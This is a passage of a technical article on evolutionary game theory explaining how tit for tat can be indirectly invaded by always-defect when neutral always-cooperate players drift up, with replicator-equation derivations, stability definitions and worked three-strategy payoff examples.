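# Indirect invasion in three-strategy replicator dynamics: how a strategy that wins in pairs can lose to a third

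## Repeated games, reciprocal strategies and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which each member plays a game by a fixed rule, called a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Much of the theory concerns whether one rare strategy, the mutant, can spread when everyone else plays another, the resident. A resident can resist every mutant on its own and still lose its place when two mutants are present together. This usually happens through indirect invasion, in which one mutant does no harm but builds up by chance, and then lets a second mutant spread that could not have spread against the resident alone.

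The standard example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose that everyone plays TFT and that mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round. A lone player who always defects (ALLD) exploits each partner in the first round but meets defection from then on. In a fairly short game, ALLD averages 1.5 per round, so selection removes it. A lone player who always cooperates (ALLC) earns 2, the same as the TFT players, so selection neither favours nor removes ALLC.

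Suppose that chance has raised ALLC to 60% of the population. A newly arrived ALLD player still averages 1.5 per round against the TFT players but gets 3 against the ALLC players, for an overall average of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4. Everyone else earns about 2, so ALLD spreads and, with these payoffs, takes over the whole population, although it could not invade a population of TFT alone. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses the same three strategies to illustrate an indirect invasion.

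### The repeated donation game

The payoffs in the example come from the donation game, the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, write the payoffs to the player choosing the row as follows:

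| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

In a single round, defecting gives a player c more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore do better to defect, and each ends up with 0 when they could have had b − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the values used in the opening example, the four payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0.

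Repetition helps only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because the other cannot respond later. Both therefore defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Theorists avoid this by making the end uncertain. After every round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 for δ = 0.5 and 10 for δ = 0.9.

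A strategy's payoff against another is its expected average per round. Write a₀ for what strategy A earns from B in the first round, a₁ for the second round, and so on. The game reaches the second round with probability δ and the third with probability δ². Adding up the rounds with these weights gives the expected total, and multiplying by 1 − δ divides that total by the expected number of rounds:

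π(A, B) = (1 − δ)(a₀ + δa₁ + δ²a₂ + …)

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, use this scaling to keep the repeated game's payoffs comparable in size to those of a single round. When ALLD plays TFT at δ = 0.5, ALLD earns 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so π(ALLD, TFT) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. TFT loses 1 in the first round and earns 0 afterwards, so π(TFT, ALLD) = −0.5.

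In that match ALLD finishes well ahead. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that TFT never finishes ahead of any opponent. It can still hold off ALLD, because success in a population depends on a player's average score over all partners, not the score difference within a match. When nearly everyone plays TFT, a TFT player scores 2 with almost every partner and an ALLD player only 1.5.

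When δ is below 1, TFT's first-round loss to ALLD lowers its payoff, so ALLD resists TFT when TFT is rare enough. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) instead averages payoffs over an endless game, where a first-round loss doesn't affect the average. TFT then earns as much against ALLD as ALLD earns against itself, and more against another TFT player, so a few TFT players can spread through a population of defectors.

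### Six simple strategies

A handful of strategies do most of the work in this literature:

- **ALLC** always cooperates.
- **ALLD** always defects.
- **TFT** (tit for tat) cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move.
- **STFT** (suspicious tit for tat) defects first, then copies the other player's last move.
- **TF2T** (tit for two tats) defects only after two defections in a row by the other player.
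- **WSLS** (win-stay, lose-shift) cooperates in the first round. After that it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects.

The name win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) comes from another way of stating the strategy's rule. A WSLS player repeats its last move after earning one of the two higher payoffs, b or b − c, and switches after earning 0 or −c. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, proposed it as a rival to TFT after it did unexpectedly well in their evolutionary simulations.

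TFT and STFT differ only in the first move, but that is enough to keep them out of step for the whole game (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **STFT** | D | C | D | C | D | C |

Each player keeps answering the other's previous move, and they never cooperate in the same round. WSLS also alternates between cooperation and defection against ALLD, but for a different reason. It cooperates, loses 1 and switches to defection. Mutual defection then earns it 0, which also counts as a loss, so it switches back and ALLD exploits it again. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, count this as a weakness that TFT does not share, since ALLD can exploit TFT only once.

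### The replicator equation

Payoffs between pairs of strategies do not yet say how a population changes. For that, theorists need a rule that turns payoffs into growth, and the standard one is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The payoff fᵢ is what a player of strategy i earns on average from a partner drawn at random, so its payoff against each strategy is weighted by that strategy's share. The average payoff in the whole population is φ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, summed over all the strategies present. A strategy that earns more than φ gains share, and one that earns less loses it. Because of the factor xᵢ, a rare strategy's share changes slowly at first, even if the strategy has a large advantage.

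Take a population of 40% TFT, 50% ALLC and 10% ALLD, again with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5. The average payoffs are:

- TFT: 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.75
- ALLC: 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.70
- ALLD: 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.10

The population average is φ = 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.70 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 1.76. Holding the resulting rates of change fixed for one unit of time gives an approximate next state:

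| Strategy | Share | fᵢ − φ | Rate of change | Share one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.40 | −0.01 | −0.004 | 0.396 |
| ALLC | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.030 | 0.470 |
| ALLD | 0.10 | +0.34 | +0.034 | 0.134 |

ALLD grows by about a third, almost entirely by displacing ALLC. TFT also declines slightly, even though it earns more than ALLC, because the defectors have raised the population's average payoff just above TFT's.

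If TFT players replace the ALLC players, the population is 90% TFT and 10% ALLD. TFT still earns 1.75, but ALLD earns only 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, below the population average of 1.71. ALLD's rate of change is 0.1 × (1.35 − 1.71) = −0.036, so its share falls from 10% to 6.4% in one step. The two populations have the same initial share of defectors and the same payoffs between pairs, and differ only in whether ALLC is present.

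The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so chance has no effect. It also assumes that partners meet at random, which rules out neighbourhoods where cooperators mostly meet one another. It has no mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Models of finite populations often include mutation but keep it so rare that the population almost always consists of a single strategy. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) covers the case where mutants are common.

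The first of these assumptions causes the most trouble for indirect invasions. In a population of only TFT and ALLC players, everyone earns 2, so every rate of change is zero. If ALLC starts at 5%, it stays there, and the replicator equation cannot produce the 60% share that let ALLD invade. A finite population can reach that share because some players leave more offspring or attract more imitators by luck, so shares can drift when selection does not hold them in place. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore uses the replicator equation to find the direction of selection at each mixture, and random drift in a large but finite population to change the mixture where selection is absent.

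### Stability against a rare mutant

Whether a resident R withstands a mutant M depends on four payoffs. Let the mutant's share be a small number ε. Then

- a resident earns (1 − ε)π(R, R) + επ(R, M), and
- a mutant earns (1 − ε)π(M, R) + επ(M, M).

Nearly all encounters are with residents, so the comparison between π(R, R) and π(M, R) settles the matter unless the two are equal. If they are equal, the rare encounters with mutants decide. Three standard definitions differ only in how they treat that tie:

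- R is a **Nash equilibrium** if π(R, R) ≥ π(M, R) for every M.
- R is an **evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS)** if, for every M other than R, either π(R, R) > π(M, R), or π(R, R) = π(M, R) and π(R, M) > π(M, M).
- R is a **neutrally stable strategy (NSS)** if, for every M, either π(R, R) > π(M, R), or π(R, R) = π(M, R) and π(R, M) ≥ π(M, M).

An ESS does strictly better than any sufficiently rare mutant, while an NSS does at least as well. Every ESS is an NSS, and every NSS is a Nash equilibrium.

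TFT resists ALLD on the first comparison, because π(TFT, TFT) = 2 exceeds π(ALLD, TFT) = 1.5. Against ALLC, both comparisons are ties, since π(TFT, TFT), π(ALLC, TFT), π(TFT, ALLC) and π(ALLC, ALLC) all equal 2. TFT is therefore an NSS, which requires only that it have no disadvantage in the second comparison, but not an ESS, which requires a strict advantage there. ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT, meaning that it earns the same as TFT at every mixture of the two.

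Each defection against a TFT player saves the defector c = 1 immediately but loses the benefit b = 3 in the next round, if there is one. At δ = 0.5 the expected loss is 1.5 and the gain is 1, so any mutant that defects against TFT earns less than 2. Only mutants that never defect first tie with TFT. They also cooperate with one another, so all four payoffs are equal. TFT is therefore an NSS here. TF2T and WSLS are neutral mutants of TFT, as ALLC is, but STFT is not, because it opens with a defection.

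Under the replicator equation, a population at an ESS returns to it after a small enough disturbance. A population at an NSS stays nearby but need not return. If a disturbance leaves 5% ALLC players in a TFT population, selection does not remove them, and a later disturbance can add more.

TFT became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began planning in 1978. It was the simplest of 14 entries in the first tournament and won, then won the second against more than sixty programs submitted by people who knew the earlier result. Axelrod tested stability with the Nash inequality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* lists as "collective stability". A strategy can pass this test even if a rival ties with it. In 1984 Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that such ties prevent TFT from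 being an ESS. As Bendor and Swistak (1998) recount the argument in *Evolutionary Equilibria*, TF2T players who enter a population of TFT cooperate with everyone and score the same as everyone, so they do not die out. García and van Veelen (2016) note in *In and out of equilibrium I* that no other strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be an ESS either, though a great many are neutrally stable. They then ask how stable "neutrally stable" really is.

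## Computing the payoffs and reading the pairwise contests

To compare a group of strategies, we start with a table of what each one earns against every strategy in the group, including itself. For TFT, ALLC and ALLD, the table has nine entries. We assume that every player always makes the move its strategy prescribes.

When TFT and ALLC players meet each other or their own kind, nobody ever defects. Each earns b − c in every round, which fills four entries. ALLD earns b per round from ALLC, which loses c per round, and two ALLD players earn nothing from each other. That leaves the match between TFT and ALLD, where only the first round counts, so its payoffs, −c and b, carry the factor 1 − δ:

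| Payoff to row | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | b − c | b − c | −(1 − δ)c |
| **ALLC** | b − c | b − c | −c |
| **ALLD** | (1 − δ)b | b | 0 |

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, so that a match lasts four rounds on average, the numbers are:

| Payoff to row | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| **ALLC** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
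| **ALLD** | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |

Under the replicator equation, the nine payoffs in this table and the starting shares determine what happens when all three strategies are present. A list of which strategy beats which may not be enough to predict the outcome, because it leaves out the sizes of the payoffs.

### Four outcomes for a pair

Take two strategies, A with share x and B with share 1 − x. The population average is φ = xf_A + (1 − x)f_B, so f_A − φ equals (1 − x)(f_A − f_B), and the replicator equation becomes

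dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)

Only the sign of f_A − f_B matters for the direction of change. Define A's home advantage as g_A = π(A, A) − π(B, A), the amount by which A players out-earn a lone B player in a population of A. B's home advantage is g_B = π(B, B) − π(A, B). Then

f_A − f_B = x·g_A − (1 − x)·g_B

This is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero throughout. The crossing point, if there is one, is x* = g_B/(g_A + g_B). Four outcomes are possible:

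| Home advantages | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One positive, one negative | Dominance: the strategy with the positive one takes over from any mixture | ALLD and ALLC |
| Both positive | Bistability: A takes over from above x*, B from below it | TFT and ALLD |
| Both negative | Coexistence: the population settles at x* | ALLC and an alternating defector (below) |
| Both zero | Neutrality: every mixture stays where it is | TFT and ALLC |

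If only one of the two is zero, the sign of the other decides.

For TFT and ALLD the home advantages are δb − c and (1 − δ)c. TFT therefore resists a rare ALLD player whenever δ exceeds c/b, which is one third here, and it takes over from any share above

x* = (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c))

At δ = 0.75 the threshold is 1/6. At δ = 0.5 it is 1/2.

None of the three pairs in the table coexists, but some other pairs of simple strategies do. Kim, Roh and Son (2014), in *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games*, ran replicator contests between strategies that remember only the previous round. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. One strategy defects except in the round after it has exploited a cooperator. Against ALLC it alternates between defection and cooperation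 and averages 4, more than the 3 that ALLC players get from one another. ALLC averages 1.5 against this defector, more than the 1 that two such defectors get from each other, because they never cooperate. Both home advantages are therefore negative, −1 for ALLC and −0.5 for the defector, and the pair settles at one third ALLC. When Kim and colleagues put 1% of the defector into a population of ALLC, it spread until the two were in balance.

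Kim and colleagues discard the first 24 rounds of each match, which removes TFT's opening loss to ALLD and therefore ALLD's advantage when TFT is rare. As a result, TFT grows from 1% to take over in their simulation, but it would die out with the discounted payoffs in the table above.

### Three meanings of "winning"

People who say that one strategy beats another may have any of three comparisons in mind:

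| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A scores higher in a match with B | π(A, B) > π(B, A) |
| A resists a rare B player | π(A, A) > π(B, A) |
| A has the larger basin of attraction | π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B) |

The resistance test requires a strict inequality. If the payoffs tie, the second comparison in the definition of an ESS applies. The basin test applies to bistable pairs, where it is equivalent to g_A > g_B. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) gives the size of A's basin as g_A/(g_A + g_B) in the present notation.

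The three questions have different answers for TFT and ALLD. At δ = 0.75, ALLD outscores TFT in every match, by 0.75 to −0.25. Neither can invade the other when rare. TFT has the larger basin, with five sixths of the possible mixtures. If δ falls to 0.4, the first two answers stay the same, but the threshold share of TFT rises from 1/6 to 3/4, which gives ALLD the larger basin.

Game theorists call the strategy with the larger basin risk dominant, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses this as the definition. Equivalently, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more in a population split equally between the two. It need not be the one that makes everybody better off. In a stag hunt that Miękisz describes in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, two hunters who cooperate get 5 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and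 a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Stag hunting spreads only if more than 60% of the population already does it, so hare hunting has the larger basin even though everybody would get more by hunting stag together. The link between basin size and risk dominance holds when players meet in pairs but can fail in larger groups. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin.

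### What carries over to many rivals

One of these pairwise results still holds when more strategies are added. If a resident R earns strictly more than each mutant when that mutant is rare, then R is stable against all of them together.

To prove it, suppose there are mutants M₁, …, Mₙ and that π(R, R) > π(Mⱼ, R) for each of them. Let g be the smallest of these margins. Let K be the largest amount by which any mutant out-earns R when the partner is a mutant, and let ε be the combined share of all the mutants. A fraction 1 − ε of encounters are with residents, where R is ahead by at least g. The remaining encounters are with mutants, where R is behind by at most K. So for every mutant

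f_R − f_Mⱼ ≥ (1 − ε)g − εK

The right-hand side is positive when ε < g/(g + K), or for every ε below 1 if K is zero or negative. Within that range, R earns more than every mutant and therefore more than the population average. R's share grows, so ε falls, which increases the bound on R's lead, and the mutants die out.

The bound does not depend on the number of mutants, so a new rival changes it only by lowering g or raising K. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove the same stability from growth rates close to a pure population. There each mutant grows at a rate of about π(Mⱼ, R) − π(R, R), which is negative whatever other mutants are present, because rare mutants rarely meet each other.

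In the table for δ = 0.75, only ALLD meets the condition. It earns 0 against itself, while TFT and ALLC earn −0.25 and −1 against it, so g is 0.25. TFT and ALLC each earn 1.25 more than ALLD against a TFT partner, and neither earns more than ALLD against an ALLC partner, so K is 1.25. ALLD therefore returns to 100% after any disturbance that leaves TFT and ALLC with a combined share of less than a sixth of the population. TFT fails the condition because ALLC earns as much against TFT as TFT earns against itself.

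A stable resident may still have a very small basin. Dal Bó and Pujals want residents that can repel an invasion of some fixed size by any mixture of rivals. They derive a lower bound on the basin's size, which can stay useful even when some of the resident's margins are close to zero. Computing the bound requires comparing the resident with two rivals at a time, so the analysis must examine groups of three strategies.

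### A tie leaves the question open

The proof fails when g is zero. A neutral mutant can drift until its encounters with a third strategy matter, and the contest between mutant and resident does not show the outcome of those encounters.

ALLC and TF2T tie with TFT in the same way, but they fare differently against ALLD. At δ = 0.75, ALLD earns 3 from ALLC. From TF2T it earns b in the first two rounds and nothing later, an average of (1 − δ)(1 + δ)b, or about 1.31. That is less than the 2 that cooperators earn from one another, and ALLD earns even less from TFT. ALLD therefore cannot invade any mixture of TFT and TF2T, but it can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC once ALLC is common enough.

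### In a cycle, no winner is safe

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy dominates one rival and loses to the other. Scissors cannot invade a population of rock players, but paper can invade and replace it. The pairwise results do not determine an overall winner or whether all three strategies can coexist.

Suppose that a win has payoff w, a loss has payoff −l and a draw has payoff 0. The same strategy wins each pairwise contest for any positive w and l, but the three-strategy outcome depends on their relative size. If w is larger than l, the population settles at equal shares of the three strategies. If w equals l, it cycles forever. If w is smaller, it spirals outwards until nearly everyone plays one strategy, then nearly everyone plays the next, and so on. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, gives the general rule for payoff tables with zeros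 on the diagonal, which is to compare the product of the three winning payoffs with the product of the sizes of the three losses.

Kim and colleagues found several such cycles among 25 behaviourally distinct strategies for repeated games. All of them passed through one strategy, which cooperates at first and afterwards only when it has just cooperated and met defection. When all 25 strategies started at equal shares, this strategy quickly declined and no oscillation appeared. The population ended at 65.5% grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, and 14.9% TFT. A cycle of pairwise wins shows that the population could oscillate, but it may never hold enough of all three strategies to do so.

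### A stable mixture may admit a third strategy

If two strategies coexist, both earn the same payoff at their balance point. A rare third strategy invades if its average payoff against that mixture is higher. Durrett uses this test to classify three-strategy games, going through the edges of the triangle one by one.

If the pairwise results show that a strategy can invade neither X alone nor Y alone, it cannot invade a stable mixture of them either. In such a pair, a rare X player among Y players gets a higher payoff than they do, and the same holds for a rare Y player among X players. The mixture's average payoff is therefore higher than the average of the two pure populations' payoffs, weighted by the shares of X and Y in the mixture. The newcomer gets at most that weighted average.

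It is tempting to assume the reverse as well, that a strategy which dominates both X and Y must be able to invade their mixture. Durrett shows that this does not follow, and a small table makes the reason visible:

| Payoff to row | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.7 | p | 0.9 |
| **Y** | p | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Z** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Z dominates both X and Y for any value of p. When p is above 0.7, X and Y coexist at equal shares and each earns (0.7 + p)/2.

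- If p = 1.2, the X–Y mixture pays 0.95. Z earns 1, invades and takes over.
- If p = 10, the mixture pays 5.35, and a rare Z player has no chance.

The pairwise directions are the same in both cases. With p = 10, Z is still a strict resident, so by the theorem on strict residents it still resists a small enough invasion. But if X and Y arrive in equal numbers, they now out-earn Z once their combined share passes about 2.2%, and they then displace it. Either alone would lose to Z from any share below 100%. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that, with three strategies, a resident can attract every mixture of itself with one rival and still lose from almost everywhere inside the triangle.

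### Basins do not add up

The X–Y–Z example relies on two rivals that help each other. Pairwise basins can mislead even without that, in a game where every strategy is a strict resident and every pair is bistable:

| Payoff to row | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | −1 | 5 | 8 |

The home advantages give the basins for each pair:

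| Pair | Home advantages | Basins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 7 | A 12.5%, B 87.5% |
| A and C | 7 and 8 | A 46.7%, C 53.3% |
| B and C | 2 and 3 | B 40%, C 60% |

C has the larger basin against A and the larger basin against B. It also earns the most when everyone plays it. Someone who had seen only the pairwise contests would probably back C to win from equal shares of all three. At equal shares, though, A earns 2, B earns 5.67 and C earns 4. Integrating the replicator equation numerically from there gives the following path, in rounded percentages:

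| Time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 48 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 59 | 36 |
| 1 | under 1 | 64 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 89 | 11 |

B wins. C even gains a little at first, because it earns more than the average that A is dragging down, but B gains faster. The difference between their payoffs is

f_B − f_C = 6x_A + 2x_B − 3x_C

so each A player is worth far more to B than to C. Without A, B would need more than 60% of the population to beat C, and would lose from an even split. With A present, B passes 60% of the combined B and C population at about time 0.36, when A still has roughly 10% of the whole. After that f_B − f_C stays positive even as A disappears, so B's lead over C can only grow. A loses every pairwise comparison of basins and is nearly gone by time 1, but it decides which of the others wins.

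The same kind of reversal occurs in models of finite populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how to compute which equilibrium such a population plays almost all the time when mistakes are very rare. *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* credits Young with an example in which a strategy is risk dominant against each rival but is not selected.

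A simple formula for three-strategy basins seems unlikely. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) offers a partial substitute for games between two separate populations. It gives a test on the payoffs that guarantees convergence to a target strategy from a given starting point. The test can certify a target that is losing ground at the start, as long as one population's advantage makes up for the other's disadvantage. With two actions per player, the test can cover the entire basin if its settings are chosen suitably, but in experiments on random games the share it covers shrinks rapidly as actions are added.

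The practical way to estimate the size of a corner's basin is to integrate from many starting mixtures and find the fraction that ends at that corner. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* does this for three strategies, using 19,701 starting mixtures on a grid with steps of 1/200.

Such counts hold for the replicator equation but may not hold under other rules for how players change strategies. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare the replicator equation with best-response dynamics, in which a small fraction of players is always switching to the strategy with the highest current payoff. The two rules produce identical basins when there are two strategies, but Golman and Page construct three-strategy games in which they lead to different outcomes from almost every starting point. The added strategy is not stable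 itself, but under best-response dynamics players switch to it first and leave it later, and by then the balance between the other two has changed.

### Games where pairs predict more

Adding the same number to every entry in a column doesn't change the payoff differences between strategies, so any table can be rewritten with zeros on the diagonal. Each remaining entry is then an invasion rate, the amount by which a rare player of the row strategy out-earns residents who play the column strategy. Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics*, study the special case in which each strategy's invasion rate λ is the same against every resident.

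If all the rates are positive, every pair coexists. Le and colleagues prove that the whole group then has exactly one stable state and reaches it from every starting mixture in which all the strategies are present. There are no competing basins to measure. The rates also determine who survives. For three strategies with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃, the weakest persists only if

λ₃ > λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂)

The right-hand side is the payoff to each of the two stronger strategies when they are in equilibrium without the third. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.8, it is about 0.44, so a third strategy with a rate of 0.6 joins them and one with a rate of 0.3 dies out.

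Even in this class, the list of pairwise outcomes is not enough to determine which strategies survive. A strategy with a rate of 0.3 coexists with either of the others alone but disappears when both are present. Le and colleagues calculate that if the three rates are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the group loses a member about 61% of the time, although all three pairs coexist in every case. Larger groups lose more members, with roughly √(2N) out of N strategies surviving on average. The final state can still be calculated from numbers obtained from the pairs, without integration.

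It is unclear how often real populations fit this pattern. Le and colleagues tested it on strains of the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* found in five countries. If each strain had one invasion rate everywhere, the quantity 1/(1 − share) for the common strains in one country should be proportional to the same quantity in another. The correlations with Denmark ranged from 0.02 for Iran to 0.65 for Nepal, which gives the pattern little support. The repeated donation game does not fit either, because ALLD has no single invasion rate. At δ = 0.75, its rate is −1.25 against TFT and +1 against ALLC.

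## Adding a third strategy and following the population

Two numbers are enough to describe a population with three strategies, because the three shares sum to 1. Every possible mixture is therefore a point in a triangle called the simplex. Each corner is a population that plays a single strategy, each edge holds the mixtures of two, and the interior holds the mixtures of all three. A strategy's share at any point is the point's distance from the edge opposite that strategy's corner, scaled to equal 1 at the corner. As the population changes under the replicator equation, it traces a path through the triangle. Paths never cross, so once a few features are known, the remaining paths are fairly easy to sketch.

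### From the corners to the flow

One could integrate the equation from a hundred random starting points and look at the result. It is quicker, and safer, to work inwards from the boundary:

1. Settle the corners. Every corner is an equilibrium, and it is stable if both absent strategies have negative invasion rates there.
2. Settle the edges. Each edge is a contest between two strategies. If they are bistable or coexist, there is an equilibrium somewhere along it.
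3. Test each edge equilibrium against the missing strategy, which can enter if it earns more there than the two strategies present.
4. Look for interior equilibria, where all three payoffs are equal. This means solving two linear equations and checking that all three shares come out positive.
5. Draw the flow. Mark the direction of change in each region and integrate from a few starting points in each.

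The early steps often determine the results of the later ones. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, notes that without an interior equilibrium, every path from the interior approaches the boundary, so endless cycling inside the triangle is impossible. If a path converges to a single mixture, that mixture must be a Nash equilibrium. The edge tests also constrain one another. Durrett shows that if all three pairs coexist, at least two of the three edge equilibria can be invaded by the missing strategy. If all three can be invaded, all three strategies persist. If only two can, the population ends at the third edge equilibrium.

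Three-strategy replicator dynamics have 49 possible phase portraits, which are drawings of the flow that ignore exact distances and speeds. This count treats a portrait and the same portrait with every arrow reversed as one. Bomze's 1983 catalogue had 47, and *Lotka-Volterra equation and replicator dynamics* (Bomze, 1995) completed it by adding two, both with a line of equilibria through the interior. To find a game's portrait, one subtracts the top entry of each column of the payoff matrix from the whole column, which leaves the dynamics unchanged. The signs of the remaining entries and of a few combinations of them then determine the isolated equilibria and their stability.

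Only 19 of the portraits are robust, meaning that they stay the same when the payoffs change slightly. Durrett's classification leaves out games with lines of equilibria because they are not robust. But TFT, ALLC and ALLD form a game with such a line, because TFT and ALLC earn the same payoff in every mixture of the two. Neutral mutants always produce these lines, so a study of indirect invasion has to include portraits that are not robust. The catalogue also gives no thresholds, and we need the payoffs to find them.

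### The boundary for TFT, ALLC and ALLD

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, the payoff table gives these invasion rates:

| Corner | Rare TFT | Rare ALLC | Rare ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | – | 0 | −1.25 |
| **ALLC** | 0 | – | +1 |
| **ALLD** | −0.25 | −1 | – |

The ALLD corner is stable and the ALLC corner is not. At the TFT corner one of the rates is zero, so the corner test does not determine whether that corner is stable.

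The pairwise contests already determine the dynamics on the edges. The only isolated equilibrium between two corners is at 1/6 TFT and 5/6 ALLD. There, TFT and ALLD both earn 0.125, while a rare ALLC player would earn −0.5, so a small group of ALLC players dies out. Any shift in the balance between TFT and ALLD grows, however, which makes this equilibrium a saddle. Every point on the TFT–ALLC edge is an equilibrium, and each needs its own test against ALLD.

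### Three payoff differences

Let x, y and z be the shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD. Their average payoffs are

f_T = (b − c)(x + y) − (1 − δ)cz

f_C = (b − c)(x + y) − cz

f_D = (1 − δ)bx + by

Subtracting the second from the first gives

f_T − f_C = δcz

TFT and ALLC behave differently only towards ALLD. From the second round on, ALLC keeps cooperating with ALLD at cost c, while TFT defects. These later rounds carry weight δ and a share z of partners are defectors, so TFT's payoff exceeds ALLC's by δcz. This difference is positive whenever any ALLD is present, which rules out an interior equilibrium.

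For ALLD against ALLC, the shares add up to 1, so that

f_D − f_C = c(x + y + z) − δbx = c − δbx

A player who switches from ALLC to ALLD saves c in every round, whoever the partner is, but loses the benefit b that TFT partners would have given in every round after the first. ALLC partners keep giving, so their share does not appear in the formula.

TFT's own growth depends on how its payoff compares with the population average φ:

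f_T − φ = y(f_T − f_C) + z(f_T − f_D)

Putting in the two differences and replacing y + z by 1 − x gives

f_T − φ = z[δ(b − c)x − (1 − δ)c]

As long as some ALLD players are present, TFT grows exactly when

x > (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c))

This is the same threshold as in the contest between TFT and ALLD alone, so adding ALLC does not move it. ALLC players raise the defectors' payoff, but they also earn less than TFT and so lower the average that TFT has to beat, and the two effects cancel exactly.

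### Three zones on the TFT–ALLC edge

At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, the three results become

- f_T − f_C = 0.75z,
- f_D − f_C = 1 − 2.25x, and
- f_T − φ = z(1.5x − 0.25).

On the TFT–ALLC edge everyone earns 2, so a rare ALLD player spreads if it earns more than ALLC. This happens when x is below 4/9, which means the ALLC share is above 5/9. Whether ALLD goes on to win depends on the last expression, which changes sign at x = 1/6, where the ALLC share is 5/6.

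| ALLC share when a few ALLD players arrive | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5/9 (56%) | ALLD declines from the start |
| Between 5/9 and 5/6 | ALLD spreads, then dies out and leaves more TFT than before |
| Above 5/6 (83%) | ALLD takes over |

TFT's share does not change on the line x = 1/6, which runs across the triangle parallel to the ALLC–ALLD edge, so no path can cross this line. Above it, TFT grows as long as any ALLD remains. TFT cannot grow forever, so ALLD has to disappear. When it does, TFT's share must be at least 4/9, because at any lower share ALLD would spread again. Below the line, TFT shrinks and ALLC shrinks faster, until only ALLD is left.

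So in this game the starting share of TFT determines the winner, regardless of how the rest of the population is split between ALLC and ALLD. ALLD wins from the region below the line, which is 11/36 of the triangle's area, or about 31%. On the TFT–ALLD edge, it wins from one sixth of the mixtures.

Longer games move both boundaries, but not by the same amount:

| δ | ALLD can enter above this share of ALLC | ALLD takes over above this share |
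|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 94% |

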